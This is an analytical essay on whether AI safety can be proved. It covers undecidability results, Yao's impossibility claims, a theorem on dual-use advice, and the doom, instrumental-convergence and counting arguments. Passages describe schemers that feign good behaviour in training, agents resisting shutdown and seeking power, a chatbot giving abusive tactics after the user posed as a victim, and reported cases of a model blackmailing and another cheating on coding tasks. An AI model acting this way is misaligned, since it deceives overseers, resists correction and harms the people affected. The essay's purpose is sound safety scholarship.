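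Two of Yampolskiy's own impossibility results have the same gap. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) asks what happens if someone gives a perfectly obedient AI the order "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has failed to follow an order. No system can therefore follow every possible order, but one that followed all except the self-contradictory ones would give its owners nearly all the control they could want. In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) claims to prove that people cannot consistently predict exactly what a smarter system will do, even if they know its goals. I can't predict a strong chess program's exact moves, or I would play as well as it does, but I can predict that it will make only legal moves, because the board software accepts no others. A safety claim needs this second kind of prediction, about what a system will never do.

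### The halting problem and the floodgates

The best-known mathematical support for this view comes from the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. This question is called the halting problem, and a result about harm follows quickly from Turing's proof.

Imagine a checker that reads any program and always answers correctly, after a finite time, whether running that program would ever do harm. To keep "harm" precise, let it mean sending the command that opens a certain dam's floodgates. Now take any program Q with any input x, and write a new program P with two steps:

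1. Run Q on x in a simulation whose outputs go nowhere.
2. If Q stops, open the floodgates.

P opens the floodgates if and only if Q stops on x. We can give P's code to the checker without running P. If the checker outputs "harmful", Q stops on x, and if it outputs "harmless", Q runs forever. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem for every Q and x. Turing proved that no program can do this, so the checker can't exist.

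For example, Q could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have been trying since 1742 to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that no such number exists. P is then harmless if the conjecture is true and floods the valley if it is false. A checker that worked on every program would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, along with every other question that can be restated as whether a program stops.

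Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, describe a more direct version. They imagine an AI that contains a copy of its own code and a copy of the checker. It runs the checker on itself, then behaves well if the checker rejects it and badly if the checker approves it, so the checker is wrong either way.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved the general result, now called Rice's theorem. If a property concerns what programs compute, rather than how their code is written, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of the code itself, such as having fewer than a thousand lines, but it does apply to alignment as Melo and colleagues define it, which is giving only outputs that a certain judge would approve.

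### What running a program can confirm

Showing that P opens the floodgates is easier than showing that it never does. If P ever opens them, it does so after a finite number of steps, so anyone who runs it for long enough (with a simulated dam) will see it happen. This works even if P accepts infinitely many inputs. The tester runs P for one step on the first input, then two steps on each of the first two, then three steps on each of the first three, and so on. Every input eventually gets enough steps, so the tester will find out if any of them leads to harm.

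So one procedure can confirm every harmful program as harmful, but no procedure can do the same for harmless programs. If one could, we could run the two procedures side by side on any program, and exactly one of them would finish. Together they would make up the impossible checker.

People can prove danger but not safety in this exact sense, which is narrower than the slogan suggests. There is no limit on how long the procedure for finding harm may take. Searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture have passed 10^18 without finding one, and we still don't know whether P is harmless or merely slow. The theorem also gives people no general way of recognising a dangerous program before it does harm. Some procedures can confirm that a great many programs are harmless, for instance by searching for a proof, but they can't do so for every harmless program.

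The asymmetry also depends on harm being an event. If the fear is that a system will never shut down after someone orders it to, observation can confirm safety but not danger, because however long the system has kept running, it might still shut down later.

### Finite machines

Real computers have finite memories, so strictly speaking the halting problem doesn't arise for them. A machine with n bits of memory and no outside input has 2^n possible states. After 2^n steps it must have returned to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats itself, so anyone who has watched for that long knows everything it will ever do. Similarly, Melo and colleagues note that if a neural network always stops and reads inputs of L bits, a tester could in principle try all 2^L inputs.

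As with Dijkstra's multiplying circuit, trying every case soon becomes hopeless. Melo and colleagues treat roughly 2^80 steps as the feasible limit, and there are far more than 2^80 possible pages of text.

In finite systems, the asymmetry between danger and safety reappears as a difference in the length of proofs. A yes-or-no question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that we can check in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. "Does any input make this network give a harmful output?" is such a question. The certificate is a harmful input, which we check by running the network once. "Is this network safe on every input?" belongs to the class coNP, where every "no" has such a certificate. A proof of safety must cover every input, and nobody knows a short certificate that works for every safe network.

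Finding the harmful input can be as hard as any problem in NP. Many neural networks are built from units that compute max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of their inputs plus a constant. If x and y are each 0 or 1, then max(0, x + y − 1) computes the logical AND of x and y, and 1 − x computes the logical NOT of x. A network can therefore compute any formula made of ANDs and NOTs. Deciding whether some input makes the network output 1 is then the same as deciding whether some combination of true and false values makes the formula true. That problem is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. If every safe network had a short certificate of safety, NP and coNP would be the same class, which most specialists doubt but nobody has disproved.

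These results concern the hardest cases, and many networks are easier. If the last step of a network replaces any output above 10 with 10, a one-line proof shows that the output never exceeds 10, however complex the rest of the network is.

### What the theorems leave open

Turing's and Rice's theorems rule out a single procedure that works for all programs, but some individual programs can still be proved safe, such as one that prints "hello" and stops. Other programs are safe, but a given set of axioms can't prove it. One example is a program that searches for a contradiction in the usual axioms of mathematics and opens the floodgates if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, this program is harmless, but by a theorem of Kurt Gödel's, the axioms can't prove that it is. However, nobody has a reason to build an AI that works this way.

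Yampolskiy addresses this objection in *On Controllability of AI*. He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that we would be "toast" if we had to control a superintelligence that arrived from outer space as a black box, but that fortunately we get to design ours. Yampolskiy accepts this in theory, but he estimates that about 1% of researchers care about safety, because about 100 of some 10,000 people at a leading machine-learning conference might attend its safety workshop. Even if those researchers are ten times as productive as the rest, he puts the chance that they build the first general AI at only about 9%. In the other 91% of cases, he says, we will face an arbitrary AI, and Rice's theorem will apply.

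But "arbitrary" means different things in the theorem and the estimate. In the theorem, it means that the checker must handle every program anyone could write, including those written to defeat it, while in the estimate it means that the developers weren't thinking about safety. Their carelessness makes a proof about their system less likely to exist, though not impossible, because people who ignore safety have little reason to build something easy to check. That is a reasonable worry about developers, but it doesn't depend on Rice's theorem.

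In the same paper, Yampolskiy also quotes a short proof that nobody can solve the control problem for all AI systems at once. This proof doesn't rely on the theory of computation. Even if a developer has proved that a system is safe, someone else can copy it, remove the safety features and distribute the result so widely that nobody can recall it. This is a more extreme version of Nielsen's worry about reused ideas. The argument is a strong objection to the claim that all advanced AI would be safe, provided that people can get hold of the system and want to remove its safety features.

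Melo and colleagues respond to undecidability by proposing that developers start with parts that provably have the desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it, instead of testing finished systems. They also describe a filter that works for any model that always stops. A judge program examines each output, and if it disapproves, the system returns a stock answer that the judge is known to accept, so the system never gives an output that the judge would reject. The filter is harder to apply to an agent, which runs a model in a loop, acting on the world and reading the results. The agent may never stop, and judging each output separately doesn't judge the whole sequence. They therefore suggest a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps.

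They acknowledge that a guarantee of halting makes alignment decidable but doesn't make a system aligned. A program that opens the floodgates and then stops still meets the guarantee. The filter also moves the difficulty to the judge, which needs a specification of harm, and nobody knows how to write one for a year of an agent's business decisions. Still, the proposal shows that undecidability doesn't make guarantees impossible.

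### The Alignment Trap

Yao's *The Alignment Trap* (2025) makes the much bolder claim that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible. Yao presents five "pillars of impossibility" and says that each would be enough on its own to establish this. The paper is a preprint, and the work of checking its core theorems in the proof language Lean was unfinished when Yao posted it.

The soundest of them is the coNP result, which Yao proves by much the same translation of formulas into AI systems. The proof covers error rates below 2^−m for systems that read m bits, and an error rate that low means that none of the possible inputs is harmful. Yao expects society to demand an error rate of about one in a billion, which the proof covers only if m is 29 or less, and a computer can try all 537 million inputs of 29 bits. Yao says that this rate falls inside the intractable region for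 any sufficiently complex system, but 2^−m shrinks as m grows, so for systems that read more bits the rate falls outside the region that the proof covers.

Yao's better argument for demanding zero harmful inputs is that an attacker or a misaligned system would search for the rare bad ones. The hardness result applies to that demand, but it still concerns the worst case over all systems, and Yao acknowledges that Reluplex, an algorithm for verifying neural networks, has shown promise on specific, bounded problems.

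The geometric argument is weaker. Yao claims that safe settings of a network's parameters have "measure zero", meaning that a random choice would have no chance of hitting one. The proof defines a safety margin that varies continuously with the parameters, calls a network safe if its margin is at least ε, and argues that a tiny change can always push the margin below ε. That is true only for networks whose margin is exactly ε. If a network's margin is 2ε, continuity ensures that all sufficiently close networks also have margins above ε, so the safe set has a positive volume around that point. Yao's own experiment is more consistent with a positive volume than with the theorem, since 186 of 50,000 randomly chosen simple policies (0.372%) met a looser standard of safety.

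Two related results rest on assumptions that contain most of what they are supposed to show. Yao proves that training will almost never find a safe policy, but takes as an axiom that the safe set is extremely thin. Yao also proves that safe policies are a vanishing fraction of all policies, by assuming that exactly one is safe. In most tasks, safety rules out some actions and leaves many others. If a system makes a thousand yes-or-no choices and only three of them have a harmful option, one policy in eight is safe, because the other 997 choices don't affect safety.

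Yao ends with three options: limit what AI can do, accept a risk that nobody can verify, or find new methods that make systems "safe by construction". Melo and colleagues recommend something very like the third, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that proving safety is logically impossible.

### Advice that the attacker can also read

*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, October 2026) presents a more careful result. It examines whether an AI can help people defend themselves without also helping their attackers, and begins with an example of a familiar trick. Claude Opus 5.5, a chatbot, refused to help a user make a coworker unhappy. When the user claimed to be the likely victim and asked which tactics to expect, it listed them.

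Mattsson and colleagues model this as a game between a defender and an attacker, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The AI gives advice without knowing who will read it. They prove that three conditions can't all hold:

1. The advice always lets the defender work out her best strategy.
2. In at least one game, it leaves the attacker unable to work out his.
3. The advice is public, including whatever the reader needs to interpret it.

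Suppose, for example, that a guard can protect either a hospital or a warehouse, and an attacker strikes one of them. A successful attack causes a loss of 3 at the hospital and 1 at the warehouse, and an attack on a guarded building causes no loss. The guard does best to protect the hospital three-quarters of the time, because the expected loss is then 3/4 wherever the attacker strikes. If the AI announces this, the attacker knows which options each side might use. He can then find his own best mixture by striking the hospital with the probability q that makes the guard indifferent between the buildings. This requires 1 − q = 3q, so q is 1/4.

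A game with two buildings can be solved without an AI. In large games, finding the defender's strategy from scratch may be too hard for either side, but an attacker who knows it can nearly always find his own by solving a set of linear equations, which is much easier. The theorem assumes that he can do this and that he can compute everything the defender can. It would still hold if he could find his strategy without any advice, but then the AI would play no part in the result.

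None of this proves doom. "Maximally harmful" means only that the attacker can play his best strategy, which the guard's best strategy already allows for. Suppose that before receiving any advice, she protected the hospital every night. The attacker would always strike the warehouse, for a loss of 1. Public advice cuts her expected loss to 3/4, even though the attacker reads it too.

Mattsson and colleagues also find cases where careful public advice helps only the defender. In one, there are four equally likely states of the world, two where only the defender's choice matters and two where only the attacker's does. If an AI announces everything, the defender's average payoff stays at 1/2, but if it is vague about the two states that matter to the attacker, her payoff rises to 3/4. In other examples they give, where the interests of the two sides are not strictly opposed, the mere presence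 of a helpful AI changes the attacker's plans and leaves the defender worse off.

Developers can also give up one of the three conditions. They can vet users, as some already do for their most capable models, or have the AI ask questions that a real victim could answer more easily than an impostor. They can encrypt advice so that only the defender can read it, or make it deliberately imprecise, though this also makes it less useful to honest users. Each option has drawbacks, and an attacker who pretends to be a defender for long enough may get past the vetting.

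The harm the attacker can do with good advice depends on the game, and the theorem doesn't determine it. If the hospital moves its most valuable equipment elsewhere, so that a successful attack there also causes a loss of only 1, the attacker still reads every word, but the guard's expected loss falls from 3/4 to 1/2.

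## The view that theory already shows danger by default

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares agree with Yampolskiy that nobody is likely to prove a superintelligence safe, but their case doesn't depend on this. They answer no in *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that any such proof could be wrong about the real world, and that even if a real proof were possible, it probably wouldn't be worth the cost. They approve of society taking justified risks, but they think this risk is enormous. If AI were a car, they would want the driver to stop because it is heading for a cliff, not because its seatbelts are faulty.

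The main claim of their book is that if anyone builds a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) with anything like current techniques and current understanding, everyone on Earth will die. This is narrower than the title, because it leaves out superintelligences that people might build after learning much more. For those built with present methods, though, the claim that "we will predictably all die" is close to universal.

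### The argument in steps

*unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that the book doesn't lay out its premises clearly or offer a testable theory. The steps below are therefore a reconstruction, with the strength of each claim in brackets.

1. A superintelligence could have almost any goal. (Possible)
2. Many different goals would lead a system to do well in training, and nearly all of them leave no room for people. (Nearly all goals)
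3. Present methods don't steer training towards the exceptions, so a superintelligence built with them would almost certainly have one of the other goals. (Nearly all systems)
4. A superintelligence with such a goal would take so much power and so many resources that everyone would die, if it could. (Nearly all systems)
5. It could. (Nearly all systems)

If all five are true, then building a superintelligence with present methods almost certainly kills everyone.

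Other versions of the argument claim less. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) examines Joe Carlsmith's version, which has six premises about the period up to 2070. The first three are that powerful AI agents will become feasible, that there will be strong incentives to build them, and that aligned ones will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. The other three are that some of the misaligned ones will seek power over people, that this will grow into the complete disempowerment of humanity, and that this disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith needs only "some" because there may be many such systems and a few could be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares need "nearly all" because their prediction is about whichever superintelligence comes first.

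### Orthogonality

Step 1 is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named. Gyges quotes it in *Counting Arguments and AI* as holding that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake.

A chess program shows why this is plausible. One part scores positions, and another searches for moves that lead to high scores. If a programmer changes the scores so that losing positions score highest, the same search will look for ways to lose just as effectively. In the mathematics of agents, a goal is likewise a function that gives each outcome a number, and a planner can work with any such function.

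Gyges accepts the thesis as roughly correct, although an agent's goals and its intelligence may be related in some cases. But the thesis is only a claim about what is possible. Gyges quotes an argument from Yudkowsky that makes this clear. A million bits could specify 2^1,000,000 different minds. The claim that at least one of them has a certain property therefore has that many chances to be true, and the claim that none of them does has that many chances to be false.

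This is a good reason to believe that some possible superintelligence would kill everyone, and an equally good reason to believe that another would be kind to everyone. It also counts against any claim about all possible minds, including the claim that they would all be deadly. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept this because they are predicting what present methods would produce, but that prediction depends on the other four steps.

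### Instrumental convergence

Step 4 relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that certain things are useful for almost any goal. Bostrom's list includes staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, developing technology and gaining resources. An AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of π could calculate more with more computers, and none if someone switched it off.

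Thorstad points out that this idea can mean that power might help an agent achieve its goals, that the agent might therefore pursue power, or that it might pursue so much power that humanity permanently loses control. Step 4 needs the third meaning. Thorstad illustrates the difference with money, which would help him with many of his goals. He hopes his employer keeps paying him, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it.

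In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) presented what they call the first formal theory of such tendencies. Suppose an agent must choose between two branches and can't go back. The left branch leads to a single outcome, in which someone switches the agent off. The right branch leads to three outcomes, and the agent can pick any of them. The outcome it reaches lasts forever, and it cares only about its average reward in the long run, so it will choose the branch that contains the outcome with the highest reward.

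Now give each of the four outcomes a random reward, drawn independently from the same continuous range. Each outcome is equally likely to get the highest one, and three of the four are on the right. So

P(the agent goes right) = 3/4

Turner and colleagues' argument doesn't require the rewards to be random. Any four different rewards, such as 0, 1, 2 and 9, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. The highest reward goes to being switched off in six of them and to an outcome on the right in the other 18. Their general theorem covers much more complicated environments but guarantees less. If the larger branch contains a copy of the smaller one, and the two lead to separate sets of outcomes, then at least as many of the reshuffled rewards favour the larger branch as favour the smaller. This is what they mean by "most" when they write that most reward functions favour keeping options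 open.

They define an agent's power in a given position as roughly how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average reward on the left is 1/2, while the best of the three on the right averages 3/4. The agent therefore has more power on the right.

The imbalance becomes extreme when one choice leaves many more outcomes open than the other. In Turner and colleagues' Pac-Man example, dying leads to one final state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. If our agent had a million outcomes on the right instead of three, random rewards would send it left only about once in a million cases. Anyone who thinks a future AI's goals are effectively random could conclude that the AI is nearly certain to resist being switched off.

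### Why trained systems are different

Developers who train an assistant to stop working when told to put a high reward on stopping, the branch with one outcome. Most rearrangements of those rewards would favour carrying on, but nobody is training agents on those rearrangements. Thorstad objects that we can learn little about an agent from how it would behave with shuffled values, unless it could easily have ended up with them. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements may be likelier than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad kinds of power-seeking.

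The theorem also applies only to optimal agents in finite environments, and trained systems are rarely optimal. Its result depends on the agent's patience too. An agent that cares only about its next reward compares just the first step on each branch, so with random rewards it goes left half the time.

Later work removed the need for optimality. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes a decision rule that takes a number from 1 to 6, chooses A if the number is 1, and otherwise chooses B. The rule isn't optimising anything, but it chooses B for five of the six numbers. The paper's result covers this rule because changing the number can redirect it from A to B. It doesn't cover a rule that always chooses A, since that rule can't be redirected. The result applies to many more systems than the original theorem, but it is still a count of settings, and a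 developer who chooses the setting and wants A will choose 1.

The count also depends on how we divide up the outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing the switched-off state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like counting sheep. If Dreamland has nine states and the other branch has three, random rewards favour Dreamland nine times out of 12. So either developers could make most agents harmless by offering them Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that the nine states are much the same and wouldn't prefer them just for their number. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the second answer, and so do I. But then we can't predict that an agent will avoid being switched off just because being switched off is one state and staying on is many.

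Showing that an agent would avoid shutdown also falls far short of showing that it would kill everyone. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents, but they don't prove it, and write that they don't yet formally understand whether or when power-seeking agents disempower others. Thorstad argues that shutdown avoidance helps explain why people might fail to stop a system that was already trying to disempower them, but doesn't show that a system would try.

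Gaining power can even be a waste of time, because an agent that already knows its goal may have no reason to pass through the position with the most options. In an example from *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), one action leads to a position with a power of 3/4 and another to a position with a power of 2/3. With random rewards, the second action is still twice as likely to be optimal.

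### Gallow's random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow (2024) grants the premise that most critics attack, that a superintelligent agent's desires are a random sample from all possible desires. Gallow then asks what such an agent, called Sia, would probably do.

If Sia faces a single decision with no later choices, she is exactly as likely to prefer any act A to an alternative B as the reverse. This holds even if A is killing everyone and B is dancing the Macarena. Gallow finds some biases when Sia has three or more options, or when one choice leads to others. She is then somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, that give her more choices later, and, in many decisions, that preserve her present desires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, disputes part of this, arguing that instrumental rationality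 doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

The bias towards later choices that Gallow describes agrees with the three-in-four result for the two branches, but it isn't a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Only one plan takes the safe option immediately, and all the others start with a round of roulette, so with random desires she is much more likely to play. A world without people might also offer her fewer choices, because other agents keep presenting her with new decisions.

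Gallow also distinguishes "more likely" from "likely". If Sia has a thousand options and one is three times as likely as each of the others, that option's probability is still only about 0.3%. And something can be useful to have without being worth the trouble of getting. If Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, developing advanced technology or taking over the world first would delay the delivery.

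The milk example is less reassuring if taking over the world is easy. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that instrumental convergence contains some truth but may have limited value for prediction, because without knowing an agent's goals we can't always tell which of its options gives it more power. He finds it more predictive, though, for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which is the kind Yudkowsky and Soares worry about. If a superintelligence could easily get control of nearly everything, most of what it might want would be easier to achieve afterwards. I think this is the best defence of step 4, but it still requires that the system want something large enough to be worth the effort and not care much about what happens to people on the way.

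### The counting argument

So far the randomness has been an assumption. The counting argument is meant to justify something close to it for systems that developers have trained. Developers adjust a network until it does well on its training tasks, but they can't simply look up which goal, if any, it has acquired. Many goals would produce the same good performance. If nearly all of those goals are bad for people, the argument concludes, the system will almost certainly have a bad one. This is how step 2 is supposed to lead to step 3. (Bengio and colleagues count in the same way, but to argue for safety.)

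Systems sometimes learn the wrong goal. Thorstad describes an agent trained to open chests with keys. It also acquired the goal of collecting keys, and when there were plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

Carlsmith's version is about schemers, AI systems that behave well in training so that they can pursue some other goal later. Almost any long-term goal could give a system a reason to scheme, but a system that does well in training without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. So "more" of the systems that do well are schemers than non-schemers, and other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

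Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody. A network that generalises has to give the right answers to problems it has never seen, while one that only memorises its training data can give any answers. There are therefore "more" networks that memorise, so by the same reasoning we should expect training to produce one of those.

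They work this out for a network that learns to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers. The network sees only 992 problems in training, and a function that fits those perfectly could answer the other 99,999,008 in any way, so 19,999^99,999,008 functions fit the training data. A function chosen at random from these would get about one in 20,000 unseen problems right, but trained networks do far better because they learn to add.

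Ordinary training produces a good network even though many bad ones are available. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained networks to do well on the training data and badly on everything else. These networks scored below 53% on a new test where guessing would score 50%, and they were often close to the network that ordinary training produced, which scored 98.5%.

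They blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to all possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with a puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the circle, and we draw a random straight line from one point on the circle to another. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on what we choose at random. It is 1/3 if we choose the two end points, 1/2 if we choose a point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the line's midpoint from anywhere inside the circle. To predict an AI's goals, we likewise need to know how training produces them, and counting the possible goals doesn't tell us that.

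### Replies to Belrose and Pope

One reply is that Belrose and Pope count the wrong things. Training adjusts the numbers inside a network, and many settings of those numbers can compute the same function. Simple functions tend to have more settings. Suppose a program has 100 bits. If one function needs 20 of them, the other 80 can take any values, so 2^80 programs compute it. A function that needs 30 bits leaves 70 free, so only 2^70 programs compute it, about a thousand times fewer. A program chosen at random is therefore much more likely to compute the simpler function. Addition is far simpler than a table of 100 million unrelated answers, so counting settings correctly predicts that networks will generalise.

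I think this defeats the parody, but it doesn't show that the original argument works. Someone still has to show that good goals are rare when we count settings instead of goals. Some commenters on Belrose and Pope's essay think good goals are rare on any reasonable way of counting, because nearly everything an AI could care about is different from what people care about. Kosoy, too, described human values to Petillo as a very narrow target, a collection of details that evolution produced by accident on one planet. Another commenter asks why the same argument doesn't rule out the useful things networks already do. For example, chatbots follow instructions in other languages even when all their examples of following instructions were in English, though no training example forced them to generalise that way.

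A better reply is that addition is a poor comparison for goals. A few new problems will reveal that a network hasn't learned to add, but they won't reveal a schemer's bad goal, because a schemer that knows developers are testing it will answer them correctly too. Perfect performance is then compatible with any goal, so success on new problems is much weaker evidence about a network's goals than about its abilities.

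But this reply only works if the system can already scheme, and has a long-term goal to scheme for, before training has given it a good goal. Scheming may also require extra computation, since the system has to keep track of both the truth and the story it is telling, and training might select against that. Simpler systems can be easy to correct. One commenter mentions an agent that learned to run to the right end of a video game level because the coin was always there. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training levels was enough to make the agent go for the coin. But that agent couldn't have pretended to want the coin, so it is weak evidence about a system that could.

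Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Their parody doesn't justify a number that low, because the chance could still be substantial for other reasons even if counting provides no evidence for scheming. They also argue that the known biases of training count against scheming. For example, training tends to produce networks whose outputs change gradually, while a schemer must change its behaviour suddenly when it sees a chance to escape. But nobody has measured how strong that effect would be in a superintelligence.

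*Counting arguments in AI safety* takes a more moderate view. It grants that the huge number of bad goals should make us uncertain about what AI systems will want, but not that it makes doom highly probable. In the discussion below it, a defender of counting offers estimates that he admits he made up on the spot. He gives astronomically small odds that a random superintelligent network would be friendly, perhaps 20% if the network starts from training on human data, and perhaps 50% after further training. These figures are not evidence, but they illustrate how much weaker the counting argument may become once we consider how developers make these systems.

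Gyges thinks that the book nevertheless depends on the count. It describes the preferences of a mature AI as "vanishingly unlikely" to be aligned with ours however developers train it. According to Gyges, nobody would use that phrase for the chance that researchers fail at a difficult task, and it makes sense only if one compares the sizes of two sets and imagines a random draw. Developers start from existing systems and from data that people produced rather than drawing at random, and Gyges thinks this makes it hard to build a capable AI that has learned nothing about human values.

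### What would make catastrophe nearly certain

Orthogonality supports only "possible", and neither the power-seeking theorem nor the counting argument supports "nearly certain" unless the goals of trained systems are close to random. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need strong further support for steps 3, 4 and 5. If each of the three has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is about 73%, which is terrifying but not near certainty. For that chance to reach 95%, each step would need a probability of about 98.3%.

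For step 3, they need a reason to expect training to produce capable systems without good goals. They compare training to natural selection, and Soares has a more general argument, which Kosoy explained to Petillo. With enough optimisation, even a crude process like evolution eventually finds intelligence, because intelligence helps in almost any environment. There is no similar pressure towards human values. If a system has false beliefs about bridges, it will build bad ones, and somebody will notice and correct it. But a system with the wrong goal can still build excellent bridges, so its work may not reveal the problem.

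This argument explains why networks might generalise well in their abilities but badly in their goals, so it would answer Belrose and Pope if it were right. The main evidence against it is that training on human data seems to give systems some grasp of what people want. Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons. That shows it understood the objection, not that it cared about it, and a polite conversation is a weak test of what a system would do with real power. Kosoy agrees that human data helps, but she has doubts about situations far from the training data and points out that more complicated concepts take more data to learn. In my view, Soares's argument makes failure quite plausible, but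 not 98% likely.

For step 4, it isn't enough that the system's goals differ from ours. As Thorstad notes, an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned too. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even an AI that cared about us to some extent would find something it liked better: "We would not be its favorite things". Whether this is fatal depends on how the system values having more of its favourite things. Suppose it controls all the world's resources, uses a share x for its favourite things and leaves the rest for people, whom it values at only 1% as much. If each extra unit of resources is always worth the same to it, its total value is

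x + 0.01(1 − x)

This is highest when x = 1, so people get nothing. If extra units become less and less valuable, the total might instead be

log x + 0.01 log(1 − x)

This is highest when x is about 0.99, which leaves about 1% for people, and that could be enough to keep everyone alive. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which may want power without wanting to destroy every competitor, perhaps because they care at least a little about the people in rival countries. To make step 4 nearly certain, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to show that a superintelligence would either care nothing about people or never have enough of what it preferred, and the remark about favourite things doesn't show either.

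Step 5 is probably the easiest to grant. If "superintelligence" means a system that can outthink all of humanity, it would probably win a serious conflict, as Yudkowsky and Soares also argue in the book. But the first system that tries to win one might be less capable and fail. That could warn people, who might then stop using present methods.

All three steps also assume that people build superintelligence with the knowledge they have now. Yudkowsky and Soares defend this assumption by saying that science is nowhere near ready, and that people are "just that far off" from being able to build a friendly superintelligence. That is a judgement about the state of alignment research, so it could change as the research does, and no theorem about possible goals can settle it.

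## The view that theory without evidence shows neither

Another way to judge what a trained system will want is to look at how trained systems behave. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, recommend this in *unfalsifiable stories of doom*, their reply of November 2025 to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They are hardly neutral, since they wrote it after critics told them that their work would destroy the world. (Matthew Barnett is not the Barnett of Barnett and Thiergart.)

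The founders want a theory of how training shapes AI systems that also predicts something about systems people can already examine. They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask for an unfriendly superintelligence as evidence. But if a theory makes predictions only about superintelligence, nobody can test it until a superintelligence exists, and that superintelligence would kill everyone if the theory is right.

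The founders' own evidence is that today's systems mostly behave well, even with new tools and in situations that never came up in training. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that companies repeatedly train chatbots to sound friendly, so friendly talk reveals little about what is inside. The founders answer that one could say this about anyone. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone. Even if most possible motives for sharing cookies are bad, nobody should believe there is a plot without specific evidence of one.

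This is a good reply to anyone who merely counts possible motives. But we trust the coworker because we know a lot about coworkers, including how rarely they poison each other. Nobody has a similar record for AI systems that had a real chance to take power.

Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some evidence in an online appendix: Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail, another Claude model regularly cheated on coding tasks, and the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". They take such cases as signs of alien drives. The founders object that this behaviour is rare and distinctly human, so it fits a theory of "human drives" better. But people have done nearly everything terrible that we can imagine an AI doing, including exterminating other peoples. A theory of human drives therefore rules out very little, and it isn't very reassuring about a system far more powerful than any person.

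The founders also reject the comparison between training and natural selection. Evolution can change only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, whereas training adjusts every parameter of a network directly. They think human learning is a closer comparison, because a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. A commenter on *unfalsifiable stories of doom* replies that developers control the parameters only through a simple scoring rule and a standard update procedure, both of which could easily be encoded in DNA. Both comparisons are theoretical, and they suggest opposite conclusions.

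### Hume on matters of fact

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave a more general reason to distrust pure theory. He held that reasoning alone can establish relations between ideas, such as the sum of a triangle's angles, but we learn what causes what only from experience. His example was Adam, who couldn't have worked out from the clearness of water that it would drown him, however well he reasoned. The claim that a superintelligence would cause a catastrophe is about causes, so on Hume's view nobody can establish it by reasoning alone. Hume also warned against predicting too long a chain of consequences, because something is sure to upset it.

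Hume's standard allows predictions about things nobody has built. Physicists had good reason to expect an atomic bomb to work before anyone had set one off, because they had measured what happens when uranium nuclei split. They were so sure of one design that the United States used it in war without a full test. The bomb was new, but the principles they used to predict it came from experiments. A theory of AI risk can meet the standard in the same way, if its principles have held up in cases people can observe and there is reason to expect them to hold for more capable systems.

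The same standard applies to reassuring theories. The claim that future systems will behave as well as present ones is also about matters of fact, and Hume argued that reason can't prove that the future will resemble the past. Assuming that it will usually works in daily life, but the assumption is harder to rely on when companies are spending heavily to build systems unlike any before them.

### If the theories agree so far

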